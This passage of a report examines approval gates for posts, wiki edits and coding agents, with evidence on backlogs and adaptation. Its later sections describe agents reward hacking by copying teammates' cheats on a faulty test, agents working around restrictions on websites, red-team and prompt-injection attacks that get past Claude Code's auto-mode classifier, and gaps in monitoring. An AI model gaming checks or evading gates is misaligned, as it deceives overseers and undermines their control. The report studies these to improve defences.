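| Share of leaders' time in the group spent on moderation tools | 25% | 45% |

The matched groups had no such drop in posts, and the share that members reported fell only from 0.78% to 0.60%. Approval seems to have kept out most of the posts that members would have reported, but the groups that used it also became much quieter.

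At first, filtering caused nearly all of the drop in posts. Members still submitted 76 posts on the first day, but by day 28 they submitted only 58. By then, about 50 posts a day were missing. Members had stopped submitting about 22 of them, and leaders had rejected or not yet approved the other 28. Discouragement therefore explained almost half the drop after four weeks, and its share may have kept growing after the study ended.

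Leaders approved about 63% of submissions in the average group, and this share stayed stable. Applying it to 58 submissions a day gives 37 posts a day instead of 30, probably because the 63% is an average that counts quiet and busy groups equally.

Leaders held back more than a third of submissions, although members had previously reported fewer than one post in a hundred, so members probably wouldn't have reported most of the rejected posts. Leaders may have been turning away adverts, duplicates or dull posts, which some groups would consider an improvement. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues didn't grade the rejected posts, so the study can't give a false-block rate. It also can't show whether the posts members never submitted were good or bad.

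Leaders in the median group took an average of 2.7 hours to respond to a post. A quarter of groups averaged less than 1.2 hours, and another quarter more than 5.75 hours. Groups that responded faster lost fewer posts, though their leaders also spent more time in the group after the change. Across all groups, the time each leader spent in the group jumped at first but returned to its earlier level by the fourth week. Reviewing mostly replaced other things leaders did in the group, some of which may have been informal checking of posts as they appeared.

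### Approval on Wikipedia

Tran and colleagues found much less discouragement on the 17 Wikipedia editions they studied. Those editions use FlaggedRevs, software that shows readers the last approved version of an article while new edits wait for review. It holds back edits by people without accounts and by newer users, but publishes those of trusted editors immediately. On German Wikipedia, an editor with an account becomes trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

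The researchers compared the 12 months before each edition adopted the system with the 12 months after. Bad edits that readers could see fell sharply. Those by people without accounts fell by 1.78 standard deviations, a measure of how much the monthly figures normally vary. This group's total edits fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, but total edits by newly registered editors and by the community as a whole showed no clear immediate drop. Newcomers were slightly less likely to return, by about 2% in the main example. The study could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so it rules out a collapse in participation but not a modest decline.

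Wikipedia exempted trusted editors, so the people who did most of the work there seldom had to wait. On Facebook, the setting applied to all regular members. This may explain much of the difference between the two.

Many Wikipedia communities still limited the system or decided against it. To find out why, Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) read 67 documents, mostly long community discussions, and interviewed seven people for *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*. One reason was the backlog. They collected waiting times for pages with edits pending review:

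| Wikipedia edition | Median wait | Wait exceeded by the slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 30 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 people who could review edits, and Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400. While an edit waits for review, readers also can't see any later edits to the same article, even those by trusted editors, so an article about a current event can become badly out of date.

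Reviewers also disagreed about what to check. Some looked only for obvious vandalism, while others wanted to verify facts, which takes far longer and may require expert knowledge. Other editors objected on principle to a new class of reviewers on a site that anyone could edit, and some thought newcomers would lose the satisfaction of seeing their work appear immediately. The software was hard to maintain, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia stopped installing it on new editions in 2017. One interviewee had asked colleagues for the numbers behind that decision and found only a general feeling that the system was harmful.

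English Wikipedia now uses a limited version, mainly for articles that people edit rarely but vandalise often. Hungarian Wikipedia turned the system off for a while, saw no improvement in how many users stayed, and turned it back on. German Wikipedia still runs it in full. After a year's trial, its editors voted 905 to 362 to keep it. They have enough reviewers to keep the wait short.

### Fewer interruptions for coding agents

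A Facebook post waits for approval once, but a coding agent may need approval many times during a task and usually has to stop each time. A task with two hours of work and 12 approval requests takes four hours if the developer answers each request after 10 minutes.

The developer's time adds up too. At the median speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, judging 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with short descriptions of the actions and 55 minutes with explanations of their combined consequences.

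According to Anthropic, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions now that auto mode has replaced manual approval as the default. This figure doesn't measure how much useful work the agent finishes. The agent could spend part of a longer run on a mistake that an early question would have prevented.

Long unattended runs make new kinds of work practical. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Under manual approval, it would have stopped at the first prompt after Zhou went to bed, so there would have been little point in starting it. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, said the research-heavy stages of its software process weren't possible before auto mode. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product. Other tools, such as the sandbox Codex uses, can also reduce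 interruptions by letting an agent do much of its work without asking.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans "ship about 25% more" pull requests. Part of this difference may come from who adopts the feature. Suppose enthusiasts complete 10 pull requests a week and other developers complete 6, whichever mode they use. If enthusiasts make up 75% of auto mode users and 30% of everyone else, the two groups average 9 and 7.2. Auto mode users would then complete 25% more even if the mode had no effect. A fairer test would assign developers to a mode at random, or at least compare the same people before and after they switched. It would also need to measure the value of the work, because a developer can split the same change into more pull requests.

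A classifier causes some delay too. Anthropic says it uses a small number of extra tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for each tool call, but the announcement doesn't include how long each check takes. If a check took one second, 1,000 of them would add about 17 minutes, or 4% of a seven-hour run. A block causes a longer delay because the agent has to find another approach or ask the user. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, but the company didn't report how many of the blocks were correct.

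The same customers still require approval when they think a mistake would be serious. Zhou checks each of Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before it goes out. The Garner Health manager doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Gusto checks every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

### The queue moves to code review

Auto mode removes many approvals during a task, but a person usually still reviews the finished pull request before it becomes part of the product. If agents produce more pull requests and the number of reviewers stays the same, the wait moves to that final review.

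The *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) from LinearB, which sells software for managing engineering teams, covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. According to the company's summary, *AI in software development*, agents' pull requests wait 17.6 hours for a review to begin, compared with 3.4 hours for work done without AI. Only 32.7% of AI pull requests are merged into the project within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of unassisted ones. The comparison doesn't show why agents' work waits longer. Reviewers may have too much to do, or may put off changes they expect to be poor or that no colleague is waiting for.

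Other reports describe pressure on reviewers. Baolin and Harvey write in *Balancing AI tensions* that the time developers save writing code often goes into checking it. In *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, Pogorelec (2026) describes similar complaints in a report from the software company JetBrains.

Companies have responded in different ways. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub now lets its AI assistant, Copilot, approve pull requests as well as comment on them. This saves reviewers' time by replacing human approval with automated approval. At Spotify, the number of code changes merged each month more than doubled with AI, and the company revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). Better rollback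 reduces the harm done by a faulty change that gets through.

### Does outside approval make software changes safer?

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed software professionals for *State of DevOps 2019*. Respondents whose organisations required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant software changes before release were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

That figure is weaker evidence against approval than it seems, because DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly and how often teams release software. An approval step that takes time will lower the score even if it prevents failures. More importantly, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to a lower rate of failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, which makes each release riskier.

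The survey can't show that approval boards cause poor results. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after something goes wrong, so troubled organisations may have more of them. Still, if outside approval prevented many failures, the survey would probably have shown some sign of it.

Records of actual changes raise similar doubts. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Of the major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are more complex, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the boards made them worse. A high approval rate could also mean that teams prepare carefully because they expect a review. But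 only 1.5% of emergency changes, which skip or speed up some of the usual checks, caused new incidents. The FCA cautions that this figure may be too low, because staff may have attributed some problems to the incident that was already open.

Neither the regulator's findings nor DORA's guidance supports abandoning oversight. The regulator found fewer incidents at firms with longer-established governance and at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, advises teams to have a colleague review each change, test it automatically and give high-risk changes extra scrutiny. A change must still wait for the colleague's review before release, but the reviewer knows the code and is more likely to be available.

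The guidance still rests on the 2019 survey, which predates coding agents. DORA's latest annual report, by DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), draws on nearly 5,000 responses and concludes that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. This finding fits the concern about review queues, but it isn't a new test of outside approval.

The finding on batch size matters for agents because a developer who is tired of prompts may ask for one large change instead of ten small ones. This means fewer interruptions, but the parts of a large software change can affect one another in ways a reviewer may miss. Batching is safer for independent actions, such as 30 supplier payments, because a bookkeeper who approves them together can still check each one separately.

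### Bots don't lose heart

When submissions fell on Facebook, group leaders had fewer posts to review. A long wait doesn't discourage a posting bot, so its operator can't count on a similar drop. The people who use the bot may still give up if its replies arrive hours late. Human members may also learn what a group wants when their posts are rejected, although the Wikipedia study found no clear improvement in the quality of edits. A bot's next post will improve only if its software uses the rejection or its developers change the bot.

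The problem of backlogs does carry over to bots, and it can become severe quite suddenly. Suppose one person can review 60 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision:

average time in hours = 1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

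| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 57 | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 61 | Keeps growing |

A reviewer who comfortably handles 50 requests an hour could therefore fall further and further behind if a bot produced a quarter more requests. During the image scandal, X would have needed about 145 moderators to keep pace with Grok, and a team of 100 would have fallen behind by another 5,400 images every hour. Grok posted images without prior approval, so the shortage of moderators left victims waiting for takedowns, whereas requiring approval would have made users wait for their images.

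A coding agent that stops at each prompt can't flood a queue this way. A developer with four such sessions has at most four requests waiting. The risk is greater when agents can submit work and immediately start on something else, as when they produce pull requests overnight.

Operators can limit a bot's submissions without discouraging it, for instance by capping pending posts at 50. The software can also discard a draft that has waited too long to be useful, such as a reply to a question on X that others have since answered. But if a bot is useful mainly because it replies quickly in public, even the median delay in the Facebook groups would make many of its answers arrive too late to help.

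## What happens when people and agents adapt

When a gate rejects a bot's draft, the person using the bot may reword the request. A coding agent usually looks for another way to finish its task after a gate blocks a command. These reactions can make a gate's measured miss rate badly out of date, even if the gate hasn't changed.

A gate's miss rate is an average over the harmful actions that testers included, so it holds only while people and agents attempt a similar mix. Suppose a gate misses 5% of one kind of harmful action and 60% of another. If nine in ten harmful actions are of the first kind, it misses 10.5% overall. If people learn that the second kind gets through more often and switch to it until nine in ten are of that kind, it misses 54.5%.

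### Trying a gate repeatedly

People can also keep trying the same gate. If it misses a share m of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Miss rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 52% | 97% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
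| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A gate that has refused an action will often refuse it again, though Claude Code's classifier sometimes gave different results from one pass to the next. Someone who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Limiting attempts can therefore protect a system as much as a better classifier would. Auto mode does this by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks.

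An operator also has to decide how much a refusal should explain. A full explanation helps an honest user ask for something acceptable, but it also helps an attacker work out what to change.

An agent may work around restrictions even when no attacker is involved. Claude did this on real websites to complete its tasks. A gate that blocks an agent's first attempt has to evaluate the second by the effects that attempt would have, because a safer alternative and a workaround may both look like a reasonable next step.

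### Outrunning correction

Correcting actions afterwards depends on people and software keeping up. Grok produced sexualised images faster than X could take them down, and a determined group can create a similar backlog by reposting the same material.

Suppose a harmful post gains 200 readers an hour and a moderator removes it after one hour. If its author reposts it immediately after each removal, and each copy also lasts an hour, the 24 copies will reach 4,800 readers in a day, as many as the first would have reached if left up. In practice each copy may start with a smaller audience, in which case the removals would still reduce the total. Software that recognises the copies could stop them from appearing, but that would be blocking them beforehand rather than correcting afterwards.

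Harm can also move to places that the correction doesn't cover. Grok's app and website kept producing sexualised images after X restricted the bot's public replies.

If people or agents shift towards actions that trigger no alerts, the operator will detect fewer problems and may conclude that the system has become safer. METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but that METR hasn't checked the patches.

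### Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode

One way to prepare for adaptation is to have outsiders attack a gate before anyone else does, a practice called red-teaming. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the British AI safety company Apollo Research describes its pilot of this practice. In two weeks of tests, its researchers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which the classifier would block. The attacks included attempts to leak data and failures of varying severity.

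Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded, with suggestions for improvement. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

The improved classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the set had contained 1,000 attacks and the old classifier had missed 120, the new one would have caught 60 of those and missed about 18 others, leaving 78 misses. Because even a successful fix can introduce new misses, testers need to rerun old attacks as well as try new ones.

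Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks while making the changes, so the result on the held-out set alone is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. But the same team wrote both sets, and another attacker might try something quite different. Neither company reports whether the new classifier blocks more harmless actions.

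Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate in ordinary use could still be higher than 7%. In March, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, even though nobody had designed them to get past it. An action that looks like an honest attempt to help may be harder to recognise than an obvious attack.

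Some of the problems Apollo Research found were design trade-offs. A gate can block a risky change when the agent first makes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early gives the gate more chances to prevent harm, but it also stops changes that would never have caused any. Giving the classifier more information helps it judge these cases, but adds cost and delay.

Apollo Research plans to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new version of a gate or when the models behind it become riskier. Either change can make the old miss rate obsolete. A more capable agent, for example, may attempt actions that nobody thought to test earlier.

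### None of 720 attacks succeeded

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against several models. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Models and product | Attacks that succeeded with automated review | Attacks that succeeded without permission checks |
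|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so the zeros are mainly evidence of the models' own resistance. They are little evidence of how many attacks the classifier would stop if a model followed a planted instruction. The Codex result is better evidence about its gate, because Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds.

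Zero successes in a test also don't mean a zero success rate. With no successes in n independent attempts, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. If each scenario counts only once, n is 72 and the limit is about 4%. The appropriate figure is somewhere between the two.

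That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the set. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison. This made the comparison fairer, but nobody adjusted the attacks to the models being tested, whereas a real attacker can study a failed attempt and change the next one.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 an outside researcher's attack on auto mode worked in 60–80% of a small number of trials. This is consistent with Trajectory Labs' result, because one new attack can succeed even if many old ones fail.

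A fixed set is still useful for comparing products under the same conditions and checking whether an update has made one worse. This comparison used versions from July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs connected all the models to the web through its own browser tools, so the comparison left out the safeguards in each company's browser tools. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it couldn't prepare Claude for the scenarios because they were kept secret.

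### People broke fewer rules after a deletion

People can also adapt for the better. If removing a comment makes its author less likely to write another like it, the removal has a benefit beyond keeping people from seeing that comment.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West looked for this effect in 412 million public Facebook comments by adults in the United States (*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, 2022). A classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone using the default settings. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment immediately and warned the author.

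It would be misleading to compare everyone whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else, because the first group probably writes more threats. The researchers instead compared comments just above a threshold with comments just below it, which should be nearly alike. User reports and other systems meant that the software didn't delete every comment above the line or spare every one below it, so they divided one difference by another:

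effect of deletion = change in later rule-breaking at the threshold / change in the chance of deletion at the threshold

Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and authors just above it later break the rules 0.06 fewer times on average than those just below it. Dividing 0.06 by the 0.5 increase in the chance of deletion gives an estimated effect of 0.12 fewer violations per deletion.

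That invented example matches the real estimate for first-time offenders over seven days. Authors just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in that week, and deletion cut further violations by about half. The reduction was still present over 28 days. Authors whose comments were deleted also wrote fewer comments of any kind at first, but this effect faded, which suggests that they came back and behaved better. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, improved by a similar amount.

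Deletion improved other people's behaviour as well. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, other participants later had fewer comments hidden or deleted. They had no sign that Facebook had removed anything, so the threat of punishment can't explain the change. More likely, they behaved better because they had no provocative comment to answer. The study found no clear effect in longer threads, where fewer people may have noticed the comment.

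Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later behaviour, but it reduced the number of people who saw the comment. The comparison may understate the benefit of deletion, because most comments just below the deletion threshold were eligible for hiding.

The study measured rule-breaking by what Facebook hid or deleted, so people who learned to make threats that the classifier missed would have appeared to reform. The findings also cover only one policy and borderline comments. One of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. Because the software acted immediately, the findings are better evidence for fast removal with a warning than for a takedown a day later.

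### Agents copied work that a reviewer had rejected

Agents also adapt to what they read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how they respond to a teammate's cheating. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of teammates' code, with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected by the system.

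| What the agent could read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Only the second and third rows come from the same experiment, so only those two are directly comparable. The reviewer in the last row approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read them cheated. When an automatic check supplied the "rejected" label, most agents copied the cheat. Rejection therefore reduced copying compared with acceptance, but agents still cheated far more often than those working alone.

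Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission; many cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The second is that any cheat, accepted or not, shows agents a method. In these tasks, the cheat was the only example of code that passed every test, so it may have been more tempting than in work where an honest solution can also pass.

The cost rule treats each harmful action separately, but agents can copy harmful actions from one another. If a gate misses one cheat and three other agents imitate it, the operator has four to repair. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours. Over three rounds, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

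#### When a correction still helps

Correction worked better when it came early. When an honest agent warned the team before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, where work was unlabelled, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning left as a note in the shared record had much less effect than one sent in the team's chat.

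Starting a new session can remove much of the influence of a cheat that an agent has read. Agents that had read an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restoring an agent's files may therefore undo the damage without removing the influence that led to it, if the agent stays in the same conversation.

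The choice of model may matter more than any label. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could read a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams of agents would cheat.

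Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it. The Facebook study gives some reason to expect this to help, because other people behaved better in threads where the offending comment had disappeared. An operator could keep rejected work where human reviewers can read it but other agents can't. But the agents would also lose the record of honest mistakes, and might repeat them.
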